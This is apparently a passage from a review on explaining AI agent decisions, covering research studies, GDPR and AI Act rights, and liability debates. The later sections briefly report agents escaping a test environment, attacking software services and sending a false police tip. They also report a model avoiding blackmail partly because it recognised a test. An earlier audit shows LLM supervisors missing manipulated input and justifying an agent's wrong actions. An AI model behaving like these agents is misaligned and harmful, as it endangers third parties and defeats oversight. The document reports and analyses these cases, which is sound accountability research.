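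### A decision tree put into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, first turn the agent's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They need only a record of what the agent saw and did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, describe an improved version:

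1. A program trains the tree to choose the same actions as the agent. It also lets the tree act for itself and adds the situations that result to the training data, so that small mistakes don't build up.
2. To explain one action, the program follows the tree from the first question to that action and keeps the questions and answers on the way.
3. An LLM receives this list, a description of the task and a few worked examples, and writes the explanation.

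The main test was a simulated rescue in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. The researchers had programmed the agents' habits, so they knew the right explanations. One habit was to explore every room before clearing any rubble. When an agent with this habit walks past rubble, its path through the tree consists mostly of questions about unexplored rooms, and the LLM can infer that it is exploring.

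Some moves fit both this habit and the more natural one of rescuing people as soon as possible. In 20 such cases where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 named the agent's strategy correctly 90% of the time when given the path through the tree. When given examples of the agent's past behaviour instead, or no information about its behaviour, it was never right, because it defaulted to the explanation that an agent in a rescue would be rescuing people.

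People found the LLM's explanations useful in two small studies. In the 2023 study, 32 participants preferred them to sentences from a fixed template, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations over them. In the 2025 study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They did better with the LLM's explanations than with none. The difference between the LLM's and the expert's explanations was not significant, but with so few participants a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Unlike the 2023 participants, they preferred the expert's explanations when they compared the two.

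Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark anything false or illogical, but what participants marked had no significant relation to the actual errors. In interviews, some participants said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the alternative because it could have been true of another agent.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That is fair for predicting the agent's next move, but the passenger wants to know what went wrong. Suppose every passenger with the old note had booked by phone, and nobody else had. A tree that splits on whether the passenger booked by phone would predict cancellations just as accurately as one that splits on the note. The LLM would then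 generate an explanation that the agent cancelled because she had booked by phone, which would match the tree exactly but be wrong. Only an intervention, such as removing the note, would expose the mistake.

### Questions for a simulator

AXIS, the system that Gyevnár and colleagues presented at AAMAS 2026, runs interventions in a simulator as it develops an explanation. When someone asks why a simulated car changed lanes, an LLM receives a description of the scene and sends commands to a driving simulator, which can remove a vehicle, add one, change what a vehicle does from a given moment, or report what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, the LLM drafts an explanation. It writes a final version when it indicates that it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

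In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. If the LLM removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. If the LLM forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, vehicle 0 has to slow down. The LLM can then answer that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being held up by vehicle 1. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the equally sensible-sounding explanation that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

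The researchers tried five LLMs on ten scenarios. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's account, and tested whether it helped a reader choose the vehicle's goal from a list:

| LLM | Correctness without AXIS | Correctness with AXIS | Goals predicted without AXIS | Goals predicted with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% |
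| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues summarise this as a gain of at least 7.7% in perceived correctness for every model and 23% in goal prediction for four of them. These gains are relative, so GPT-4.1's 23% is a rise of 14 percentage points, between two figures that each have a standard error of about 10. DeepSeek-R1's rounded scores give a gain in perceived correctness of about 7.2%, slightly below the stated minimum. Prediction of the vehicle's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

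The "reader" was another LLM, Claude 3.5, so the study does not show that people understood the explanations better. AXIS was also scored on its best-rated explanation from several rounds, whereas the LLM without AXIS had only one attempt, so some of the gain in correctness may come from picking the best of several drafts. But the researchers report that even intermediate explanations could beat the baseline, so selection is unlikely to account for all of the gain.

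AXIS did worst when a vehicle behaved irrationally or the cause was hidden from view. The LLMs' reasoning relied on everyone driving sensibly, and they never tested what would happen if someone didn't. The same assumption would be a problem in the airline's case. An LLM that could rerun the booking agent would probably try waiving the fee, because a fee is a sensible reason to cancel, but it might not try removing a note from two weeks earlier.

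### Audits of LLM narrators

Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, names three risks of using LLMs as explainers: they make things up, avoid conflict and oversimplify. He weighs these risks against their ability to answer follow-up questions and adapt to the listener. A small study by Zhang and colleagues gives some support for the value of follow-up questions. Five participants could question the LLM after reading its explanation, and they found this helpful mainly when the agent's behaviour surprised them.

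*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, an audit from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested LLMs as supervisors that had to explain the decisions of an agent working with data from the German electricity grid. The researchers added a false 600 megawatts to the agent's observations at each step, which moved its estimate by 490 megawatts. None of 30 explanations flagged the manipulated input.

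This is less damning than it sounds, because the shift was about 0.9% of the grid's capacity and the audit tested only this size of manipulation. The audit also didn't compare the LLMs with a simple statistical alarm, so nobody knows whether the false data was easy to detect by other means. And 0 in 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%. A second result in the audit may matter more to someone who receives explanations. When the agent had done something objectively wrong, the LLMs justified it 80–95% of the time, although their prompt encouraged them to agree. Few companies instruct their customer service to look for the company's mistakes, so an airline might well write a similar prompt.

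Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, checked whether an LLM bases its explanations on the data it is given or on what it remembers about a familiar task. They collected 44 failed landings from Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement learning test in which an agent has to land a small spacecraft upright. They had three LLMs explain the failures, then disguised the game by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers that described the spacecraft.

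Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct under the disguise, but more concise and no less helpful, according to the scores. DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. The first two models may have been relying on what they already knew about the game. Such knowledge can help to explain behaviour, such as why a lander crashed, but relying on it is a fault when the agent does something unusual, as with GPT-4 and the agent that explored first. GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that their disguise did not completely stop the models from recalling the game.

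### What readers notice

Fixed templates are an alternative to an LLM for wording explanations. A programmer writes sentences with gaps, and the software fills them with values from the explanation method. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 20 conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk. Nine AI experts and eleven lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5, though some rated only part of the set.

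| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Lay people: template | Lay people: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the LLM's answers more plausible and more useful than the templates. The experts thought the LLM's answers were less accurate, while the lay people thought they were slightly more accurate. The difference among lay people could be due to chance (p = 0.42), so it is safer to conclude that they did not notice the loss of accuracy that the experts saw. But raters within each group barely agreed about factual correctness, which is a problem for a study that uses expert opinion as its standard.

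The LLM failed most clearly when explaining SHAP scores. The researchers had reversed some bars in a chart so that a bar pointing right always meant a good result, but the LLM sometimes read them as if they had not been reversed. Experts rated its SHAP answers 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Lay people also marked these answers down slightly, but still preferred them to the templates.

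Ratings don't show what people do with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers decided whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. The table gives the share of final answers that agreed with Theta's:

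| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers. People trusted wrong answers so readily because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the overall levels mean little compared with the differences between columns. Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale of 1 to 7. Without sources, explained answers scored 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong.

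An explanation in this experiment was an argument that the answer was correct, and it did not describe Theta's internal process. The passenger faces a harder task than the participants did. She could look up whether two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but she cannot look up why an agent cancelled her flight. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but a false story about the change fee may not contain a contradiction.

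People also prefer some kinds of explanation to others. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, 2025), Gyevnár and other colleagues asked 54 people to explain what self-driving cars did in 14 scenarios, and 382 others to judge the explanations. The judges rated explanations by purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, and the more an explanation seemed to cite a purpose, the higher they rated it.

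People like explanations such as "The agent wanted to save you money" best, but these are the hardest to establish from behaviour. The engineer can test an explanation such as "The agent would probably have changed the date if an old note had not been in its instructions". The airline can make that explanation easier to trust by attaching the note, its date and the results of the reruns, much as sources helped Theta's users. It could also put those facts into a template and leave the LLM to answer questions about them.

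### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are the decisions covered by Article 22, which a machine makes without real human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

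In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 on what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

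The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. The airline therefore could not refuse a request for the information just by saying that its supplier's model is confidential.

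Article 22 arguably covers the cancelled booking. No person took part in the decision, and the agent used the passenger's data. Ending her contract with the airline looks like a legal effect, and the guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the cancellation of a contract as an example. The airline could reply that the agent had decided nothing about her and had only misunderstood a request, and that Article 22 is aimed at judgments about people, such as credit scores. The passenger seems to have the better argument, because she had not asked for a cancellation, but a court could disagree. If a member of staff had properly reviewed and approved the cancellation, the passenger probably could not rely on this part of Article 15.

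She would still have the ordinary right of access in the rest of Article 15, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. The note "customer wants to cancel" is personal data about her, so the airline would have to show it to her if she asked for her data, and it would reveal the cause. She could also have the note corrected.

If Article 15(1)(h) does apply, the engineer already has the information the Court described. The airline could write that software cancelled the booking without human review, that it used her message, the fare rules and a stored note, and that in repeated tests it cancelled far more often with the note than without it. This covers the procedure, the data and the effect of changing the data. The judgment gives no reason to think the airline would also have to explain the network's internal computations, and the complete trace of the run would be a worse answer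 both legally and practically.

The word "actually" rules out the story about the fee. An LLM that writes a plausible reason without evidence has described principles that the agent did not apply, even if the explanation is concise and intelligible. The duty is also harder to meet when no single item of data made much difference, as when an agent weighs thousands of weak cues. The Court was considering a credit score and did not address such a case.

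### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as an agent that runs an electricity grid.

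Article 86 doesn't cover the cancelled booking either, because selling and changing airline tickets is not on the list. It could apply if a bank used the same kind of agent to assess a consumer's creditworthiness and refused a loan. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it would also cover a loan officer's refusal based on the agent's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already give the person a right to an explanation.

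Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date is the one for Annex III. The European Commission's original proposal postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties attached to them, but not Article 86. On that wording, the right formally applies already, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not. A refused borrower would be unwise to count on it before December 2027, but can use the GDPR in the meantime.

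| Duty | Does it cover the cancelled booking? | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | The stored messages, booking and note |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Probably | An accurate account of the process, and tests of which data changed the result |
| Let a person review the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Probably, on the same conditions | Staff with the power to reverse it |
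| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | No | For the bank: records of how staff used the output, and the facts that the decision rested on |

An organisation can meet all of these duties without knowing what inside the model caused its behaviour, but it needs good records and, for the second duty, the ability to run the agent again. If a supplier has withdrawn the model by the time the passenger writes, the airline may be unable to give a truthful account of what made the difference. For the bank, Article 86 leaves open whether the "main elements" are the facts in the file or the facts that influenced the model. If they are the latter, the bank also needs to be able to run the agent again.

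### Restrict the agents, or test them and assign liability

Some people think these duties come too late, and that companies should not deploy agents whose behaviour nobody can explain. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinise. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and cases in which agents attacked the software service RubyGems, broke out of a testing environment to hack several companies, and sent a false tip to a real police department.

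The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a related case before LLM agents existed, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation added to an opaque model will sometimes be wrong, and that for many decisions based on tables of data, a model that people can read works just as well. Her argument is strong for credit scores but weaker for the airline's agent, since no readable model can handle whatever a passenger types.

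On the other side, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with good evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. On this view, regulators should require careful tests of what a system does, and courts should make companies pay when it causes harm, much as airline staff are already tested and airlines are held liable for harm their staff cause.

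A company can be liable for what its AI system does even if nobody can explain why the system did it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the airline was responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. This presumption shifts more of the risk to companies that cannot explain their products. However, the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a passenger in Moffatt's position would have to rely on the contract with the airline.

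The comparison with aspirin is flawed in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised that it was being tested, whereas a drug cannot recognise a clinical trial. The model behind an agent may also change within months, while people take the same aspirin for years. Compensation does little good if the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Liability also still requires records, because someone has to show that the agent caused the loss, and the company may hold the only log.

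Supporters of restriction also face a difficulty, because they must define "cannot be explained". If it means that nobody can trace the network's computations, the rule would ban every LLM agent, including ones that only look up departure times. If it means that the company cannot produce any explanation on request, an LLM can satisfy the rule with a fluent but made-up one. A workable rule would need to require explanations that pass tests, such as changing the named cause and rerunning the agent to see whether its behaviour changes.

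Restricting actions may be easier than restricting agents. A confirmation step can prevent unwanted cancellations without anyone having to explain the airline's model. Restricting actions is much harder when an agent writes and runs its own programs, because no short list covers the harmful things it could do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this kind, and the argument for restriction is strongest for them.
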